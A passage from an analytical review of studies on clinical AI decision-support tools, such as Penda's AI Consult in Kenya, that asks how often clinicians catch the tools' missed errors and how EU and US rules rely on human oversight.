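In one published example, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. A blood test in the record showed anaemia, which the clinician had not mentioned. The tool issued a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. But the alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, even though the record also contained a negative strep test and described a throat without pus. A negative strep test doesn't rule out every bacterial cause, but a careful colleague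 might have asked about it. A clinician who fixes the problem flagged in a red alert and then sees a green tick could easily assume that the whole diagnosis is sound.

### Errors with and without the tool

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, it ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded ratings without displaying them. Fifty-seven clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper's group counts add up to 39,579 visits, although its abstract gives 39,849.

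A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 visits. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than clinicians without it. These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

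UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that such high starting rates and an unusual measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the benefit. Agreement between two physicians on whether the same visit contained a diagnostic error was also low, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the physicians rated what clinicians wrote. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care.

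In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

### Red ratings left unresolved

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on the tool was the share of visits "left in red", where the last rating in at least one category was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so the alerts were changing little. In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, training sessions presented cases in which a red alert had improved care, and managers sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians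 with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

Promotion may not explain all of the improvement. In February, Penda also revised the model's instructions and fixed software that slowed down when many people used it at once. Early that month, red alerts did not always appear on screen, so clinicians may never have seen some of the alerts they seemed to ignore. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% in the main period, but the confidence intervals overlap.

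Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first rating in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. But ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate also gives them a reason to satisfy the model, which they can sometimes do by adding a sentence to the note. Both explanations could be partly true.

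Even after the promotion, one visit in five ended with a red rating the clinician had not resolved. Some of those alerts were probably wrong. One clinician complained that the tool rated injections red even when clinicians had noted that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. As with the forced checks tested in laboratories, making people acknowledge a message doesn't ensure that they act on it.

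### What a green rating means

The physicians' ratings show how often each colour was right, because the researchers compared them with the tool's final rating in each category.

| Share of visits with an error | Final rating green | Final rating yellow | Final rating red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
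| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

The study therefore measured how often green ratings missed errors. The physicians found an error in one in five green diagnoses and one in three green treatment plans. Errors were much more common with yellow or red, so green was still some evidence of good diagnosis and treatment. For the choice of tests, the colour did not indicate whether there was an error.

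The widths of the published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the number of visits behind each percentage, which the table doesn't give. By that estimate, about 28% of diagnostic errors and 11% of treatment errors had a green final rating, and only about 16% of diagnostic errors and 25% of treatment errors had a red one. More than half of both kinds were yellow, and clinicians could leave yellow messages unopened. Because these are final ratings, they exclude errors that clinicians corrected after an alert.

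Most of the errors that received a green rating were probably failures to object in the strict sense. The physicians saw only the record, so the model also had the information needed to detect any fault they correctly identified. The exceptions are cases where the physicians were wrong, and their disagreements suggest there were quite a few.

The tick shows the clinician that the tool has run, which removes one of the ambiguities of silence described in the theory section. It also indicates that the model flagged no problems, but it doesn't list what the model compared.

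A clinician who opens a green message may find an outright endorsement. In one example, a 16-year-old had a fever, a sore throat and a positive strep test, and the message confirmed that these findings fitted the diagnosis of strep throat and advised the clinician to go ahead with antibiotics. That endorsement was justified, but a similar green message about a wrong diagnosis would be false confirmation. Some clinicians seem to use the tool for reassurance. One wrote in a survey that it "helps one know when they are on the right track", while another noted that it doesn't detect every error.

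Nobody has shown whether the tick makes Penda's clinicians check less. This can't be determined from the table, which combines visits in which clinicians saw the rating with visits in shadow mode, when the tool hid it. Researchers could take visits whose first diagnosis rating was green and test whether clinicians who saw the tick later corrected fewer wrong diagnoses than clinicians who didn't. There is reason to expect some effect, because the radiologists missed cancers after a false "normal."

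Using GPT-4o may have made wrong green ratings more common. AI Consult asks it to judge the clinician's diagnosis, and in the model tests described earlier, GPT-4o was among the models that clinicians' mistakes misled most. Penda chose it for its speed, because late feedback was of little use. AI Consult can use other models instead, and newer ones might miss fewer errors.

### When agreement looks like accepted advice

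An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024. Clinicians used it mainly for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Such a tool can't object to a diagnosis the clinician is sure of, because the clinician never consults it. Obong'o and colleagues recommend alternatives to tools that run only on request.

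In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this version. The reviewers found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes for 547 visits (37%). The tool made a harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. Clinicians acted on beneficial advice in only 22% of cases. The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice.

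The paper's own audit of the 37 recommendations that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns suggests a less alarming reading. Most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians "followed" this advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. The gap between 58% and 22% may therefore partly reflect how much easier it is to keep a plan than to revise it. The harm in those cases is also better described as the model's failure to object than as bad advice.

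The same review gives a rough count of silent misses. Clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan in 420 visits. The tool had given explicit, helpful guidance in 362 of these and apparently had not in the other 58. Disregarded advice was therefore about six times as common as missing advice, which made it the bigger problem for this version of the tool.

Clinicians' ratings revealed none of this, since clinicians have no reason to mark down a response that agrees with their mistake. In the 2024 study by Obong'o and colleagues, clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated.

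### The randomised trial and other deployments

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the automatic version, designed to measure patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed 9,347 visits. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody added incentives to promote the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

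The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the tool was associated with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so its results don't rule out a modest benefit.

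Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records did find better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Review of 1,000 red alerts | Share |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
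| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

Clinicians thus ignored these alerts far less often than hospital doctors override rule-based ones. But the experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232. In at least 484 of the unjustified cases, the clinician had followed at least part of the advice. Partial compliance may often have left out the part that mattered, so counting it as acceptance would be too generous.

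The 4.2% is not a false alarm rate either, because an alert can be safe and appropriate but unnecessary, such as one that recommends a harmless extra question about a sound plan. In the study by Korom and colleagues, which offers a stricter test, physicians found no treatment error in 32% of visits where the treatment alert stayed red and no diagnostic error in 54% of visits where the diagnosis alert stayed red. Those figures probably overstate false alarms, because clinicians had already resolved some of the correct alerts.

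The trial's review of alerts covered only red ones, so it did not count the errors that the tool rated green. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the tool's inputs, outputs and colours, along with the experts' scores for the 2,000 records, within a year of the paper's publication in June 2026. Other researchers could then count those errors.

Evidence from other deployments is thinner. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes a tool called AIFYA that staff used for 550 newborns at four facilities in rural Kenya. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving about 10% that were neither. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department pilot in which the tool appeared safe, but clinicians' use of it declined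 over four weeks. AIFYA's figures measure the accuracy of its advice, and neither study shows how often a checker misses a fault.

### What clinics reveal and what they hide

Field studies can reveal problems that vignettes can't reproduce, such as a slow network. Penda discovered the slow responses only by watching clinicians at work, and found that some wrote up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, too late for a warning to help. Field studies also measure habits that take weeks to form, such as the declining use in the emergency department. Good performance on written cases doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan comparison in which models outscored clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, yet the trial at Penda found no clear reduction in treatment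 failures.

Field studies also test tools on faults that arise in ordinary practice, at the rate they normally occur. Reviewers found problems in about a third of visits at Penda, so a larger share of the same tool's alarms would be false in a hospital with fewer errors. But most of the faults at Penda were clinicians' errors of judgement, and none of these studies measured how often information in the record was false.

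Faults that nobody notices are seldom recorded. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with leading her to an infant's heart murmur. She says she would otherwise have missed it and the child would have gone home. If the tool had shown a green tick, the case would not have been reported or entered in any error log.

Safety reports can also miss a model's failure to object. If the physicians' ratings in the first study held for all its visits, about 12,000 visits included a diagnostic error, most of them presumably minor. Staff filed 12 safety reports. Seven involved clinicians who had the tool, and in three of those the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One of the three involved a child wrongly diagnosed with peptic ulcer, another a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the third a positive test for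 a stomach infection that the clinician overlooked. Korom and colleagues accurately report that the tool did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases, but this leaves out failures to object, which may have contributed to harm if the clinician took the tool's silence as approval.

Expert review of records finds many more faults, but only those visible in the record. Both the reviewing physician and the model can flag a recorded weight of 44 kg for a six-year-old. But if someone typed 26 kg for a six-year-old who weighs 20 kg, the entry would be plausible. The model would rate the dose green, the physician would agree, and researchers would count a 30% overdose as correct treatment. To find such faults, researchers would have to check the record against the patient, for example by reweighing a random sample of children or having a second clinician take the history again. The sample should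 include visits the tool rated green, because nobody otherwise has a reason to check them.

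## Interviews, surveys and the rules on human oversight

Visit records show whether a clinician changed a plan, but rarely why. In interviews, clinicians can explain their reasons and describe checks that logs don't record. Interviews also help show whether clinicians work the way the rules on human oversight assume.

### How German trainees check an answer

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in south-west Germany. They contacted 48 trainees, of whom 23 replied. The interviews took place by video between March and June 2026 and lasted 38 minutes on average. Fifteen of the 17 used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service, and usually on their own devices.

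Fourteen trainees used AI as a source of ideas, such as diagnoses they hadn't thought of. Nine used it to check an assessment they had already made. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainees described five ways of checking the AI's output. The last column applies each to the six-year-old whose weight of 44 lb was recorded as 44 kg.

| How trainees said they check | Trainees who mentioned it | Likely result for the 660 mg dose |
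|---|---|---|
| Compare it with guidelines or a standard reference | 12 | Confirms the rate of 15 mg/kg |
| Judge it by their own medical knowledge | 9 | Exposes the error if they notice the weight and know what six-year-olds weigh |
| Read the sources the AI cites | 6 | Confirms the rate of 15 mg/kg |
| Question the AI about its answer | 6 | Exposes the error if they ask about the weight |
| Discard the answer if a contradiction remains | 4 | No effect unless another check has revealed a contradiction |

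These were open conversations, so trainees may use methods they didn't mention. But the list suggests that they look for the kinds of error twelve of them had seen, where an AI invented facts or references or contradicted itself. Looking things up is a good defence against those errors. None of the five methods involves going back to the patient or asking whether the information given to the AI was right.

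Nine trainees said that AI can create false security. One described feeling it when the AI "comes up with the same [idea] as I do now". Four of the nine also used AI to check their own assessments, so being aware of false confirmation evidently doesn't stop doctors from seeking it. One trainee said that a hospital doctor can call a senior physician, but a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask AI. Another pointed out that a suggestive question can lead the model to confirm what the doctor already believes. Three admitted that AI output had strongly influenced them or nearly had.

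### Chat, pictures and voice

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, interviewed clinicians and also watched them work. Twelve clinicians thought aloud while working through complex written cases in 90-minute online sessions. The first seven could consult a chat model whenever they liked. They gave the model plenty of detail about the patient, but then skimmed its answer for a single cue that confirmed their view and moved on.

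For part of the session, the other five followed instructions to write a note to a specialist, as they might when referring a patient, and then give it to the model. Clinicians engaged more deeply with the answers they got this way. They also found the AI's reasoning easier to inspect and criticise when it was laid out visually. They found voice disruptive and disliked probabilities and nested screens.

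Deeper engagement doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, and some of that engagement may have come from the researchers' guidance. Writing a referral note could help doctors notice bad input, because a doctor who writes "six-year-old, 44 kg" may see that the age and weight don't fit. But doctors usually state their suspected diagnosis in a referral, which could steer the model towards it.

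*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* tested AICare, a tool that estimates the risk of death for kidney patients and of premature birth for pregnant women. Sixteen clinicians at three Chinese hospital sites each assessed five cases with the tool and five without it. With the tool, they were more confident but not significantly more accurate. The researchers also had usable screen recordings for 12 of the clinicians, nine senior and three junior. On average, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times and the juniors 0.6 times. Seniors also compared the patient's history with the current results more often, 1.7 times against 0.4.

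The paper concludes that experts tested the tool's logic, and warns that juniors may accept its output passively. The recordings don't establish passive acceptance, because cursor movements show only where people looked. At the one hospital with usable accuracy figures, the juniors' accuracy fell from 73.3% without the tool to 60.0% with it, while the seniors' rose from 56.0% to 80.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the juniors' fall amounts to two answers out of 15. The paper defines juniors as having no more than five years' experience and counts three at that hospital, but its list of participants shows only one.

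The interviews are more useful for designing displays. One chief physician objected that the written summary mentioned digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. An obstetrician questioned how the tool filled in missing data. Both noticed a problem with the tool's premises because it displayed the data it used. A resident added that the tool couldn't detect changes in a patient's mental state or swelling, which a doctor can see at the bedside.

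The paper recommends showing a short summary first and the details on demand, but Rahdari and colleagues found a dislike of nested screens. A compromise would be to keep the few most important inputs, such as a child's weight and age, on the first screen and put the rest behind a click.

### What clinicians cannot report

Clinicians can describe which checks they use, why they skip them and what irritates them, but they don't know what share of errors they catch because they are unaware of the ones they miss. Five of the German trainees had noticed few or no hallucinations. The AI may have made few mistakes in their work, or the trainees may have overlooked them, and researchers can't tell which from an interview.

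Statements about independence have the same weakness. Fourteen trainees said that the decision remains with the physician, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. The trainees were sincerely describing how they intend to act, but people don't always act as they intend. The AICare paper cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which novices tended to follow wrong AI advice even when they claimed to be sceptical. In the experiments described earlier, physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse with planted errors.

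Researchers could combine self-reports with observed behavior by planting a few errors in a simulated clinic, recording what each doctor opened and changed, and only then asking how the doctor had checked. Comparing the answers with the recordings would show how far self-reports can be trusted. For example, a doctor might report comparing every dose with the patient's weight but never have looked at the weight.

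### What EU law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

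That part of Article 14 will achieve little if suppliers can satisfy it with a line of text reminding doctors about automation bias. In the mammogram experiments, even a strong warning had no detectable effect on how often participants missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. The requirement about malfunctions could be more useful if it led suppliers to show whether each check had run. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a supplier could provide all the required functions without knowing whether doctors use them successfully.

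*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Hospitals will need to know whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant change, since the replacement could alter how often the tool objects.

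The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. Eight of the 17 German trainees wanted structured training, and six wanted to see examples of AI getting things wrong.

The duties for medical devices may change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains that the European Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for these products. The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk, though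 its members have a commercial interest in testing.

Much everyday use of AI falls outside these rules. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) notes that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. A trainee who asks ChatGPT for a dose on a personal phone is probably using a product that was not designed for clinical oversight.

### When US regulators exempt software

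The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one is that it must not analyse medical images or certain signals. The X-ray and mammogram readers in the earlier experiments would therefore count as devices, while a language model that reads notes and suggests a treatment might not. The software must also work with medical information and support a healthcare professional's decisions. Under the fourth criterion, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways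 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The American exemption thus depends on the clinician as a check. In the EU, human oversight is one of several duties imposed on regulated software, but in the United States a clinician's opportunity to review a recommendation helps to exempt the software from device regulation. That opportunity doesn't guarantee a good chance of finding the fault. A doctor shown "15 mg/kg × 44 kg" and a link to the dosing guideline could review the whole basis for 660 mg and still approve it.

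CITI Program, a US provider of research training, reports that the FDA advises developers to include context in a tool's output, such as missing or unusual inputs. A tool that followed this advice would mark a weight of 44 kg as unusual for a six-year-old, if it compared weight with age.

The 2026 revision also changed how the FDA treats automation bias. Under the earlier guidance, a high level of automation or an urgent decision could count against the claim that software only supported a clinician. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed that discussion, which lets more software avoid regulation. According to The National Law Review, the agency now considers automation and urgency when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. CITI Program adds that software for urgent, critical decisions generally fails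 this test because clinicians lack the time.

Asking about time is right, but urgency is only one reason clinicians may have little of it. A family doctor with a full waiting room may spend a few seconds on a routine prescription, even though the decision is not urgent.

### Whether the clinician should be the last check

According to an article in Medical Brief, most current frameworks, including one from the doctors' protection organisation Medical Protection, require a clinician to supervise and sign off AI output.

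Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the *BMJ* that human oversight depends on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients while reliably detecting errors in complex AI systems. They object that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who call the oversight "symbolic rather than substantive" because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to a quick approval. Both articles present arguments rather than new measurements, but the miss rates in the experiments support their doubts about relying on clinicians alone.

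Some critics go further and say that clinicians make good AI worse. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in which the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites tests of complex medical reasoning in which AI alone has already outperformed both, but acknowledges that these tests don't reflect the full range of clinical practice.

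Those results are a serious challenge to having doctors review an AI's reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence about cases where the input is wrong, because tests of reasoning usually start from a correct written case. Removing the doctor would remove someone who might look at the child, and an AI with only the faulty record would still order 660 mg, however well it reasoned, unless it questioned the weight.

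EMARKETER reports that in a survey by Sermo, a social network for physicians, 99% of respondents said physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None said AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. Physicians have a professional stake in the answer, and their wish to keep this authority isn't evidence that they would use it at the right moments.

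Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen make the best defence of clinician review, and they accept much of the criticism. In a commentary presented in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they agree that a clinician's involvement isn't meaningful oversight by itself. They argue that human judgement can protect patients if clinicians know the system and have the time to assess its output, the authority to challenge it and the ability to intervene.

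To meet these conditions for the 660 mg dose, the doctor would have to know whether the tool checks weights against ages, have time to look at the child, be free to refuse the dose, and be able to correct the weight everywhere it has been copied. A hospital could test whether its clinicians meet each condition. It may find that some meet none of them, such as a doctor who approves dozens of drafts from another building at the end of the day.

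Bedside clinicians can also check the patient directly, and reasoning about a false record can't replace that. This is a good reason to keep them in the process, and to ask them to check particular facts rather than everything an AI writes. A doctor can usually tell whether a child looks closer to 20 kg or 44 kg, but would struggle to find one false sentence in a summary of 200 old notes.

Checking can also happen at other stages. The commentary from Duke and its partners covers the whole life of a tool, from purchase through monitoring to withdrawal. Independent testing before use can show that a model fails to flag implausible weights, and a hospital could then refuse to buy it or add a separate check, but testing can't catch a weight that a nurse mistypes later. Independent monitoring can reveal that a tool has stopped giving warnings, as the team in Boston eventually discovered with its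 thyroid alerts, but usually only after the tool has failed to give warnings for some patients.

Hospitals could also employ specialist reviewers, who would have more time and know more about the tool's weaknesses than a busy doctor. Pharmacists already do similar work for prescriptions, but the overridden digoxin warning and the unanswered reviews in Shanghai show that specialist review can fail. Reviewers who see only the record would also be misled by its errors, so they would need an easy way to ask someone at the bedside.

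### Legal liability and disagreement

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor must document and justify the decision, and could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to agree with the AI even when confident that it is wrong.

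Doctors face different incentives when a tool fails to object. If it returns 660 mg without comment, they have no override to justify. They could still be liable for the overdose, but that risk is remote and invisible when they sign, whereas the paperwork after an override is immediate. Liability might therefore make doctors too willing to obey a false alarm without making them much more likely to question a dose that triggered no warning. The AICare paper cites Hussain and colleagues, who call clinicians "liability sinks" when they are responsible for AI errors they cannot understand or prevent.

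The thyroid case is hypothetical, and direct evidence about liability is scarce. The closest evidence comes from the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists requested more unnecessary scans when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. But the experiment didn't vary who was legally responsible, and fear of embarrassment could have had the same effect.

A better test would give doctors the same cases and AI output, but randomly assign whether each is told that the doctor, the hospital or the developer is liable for errors. Some cases should contain a false warning and others a wrong patient weight that the AI does not flag. Researchers could then measure whether a change in liability makes doctors more willing to reject false warnings, more likely to question the absence of a warning, or both.
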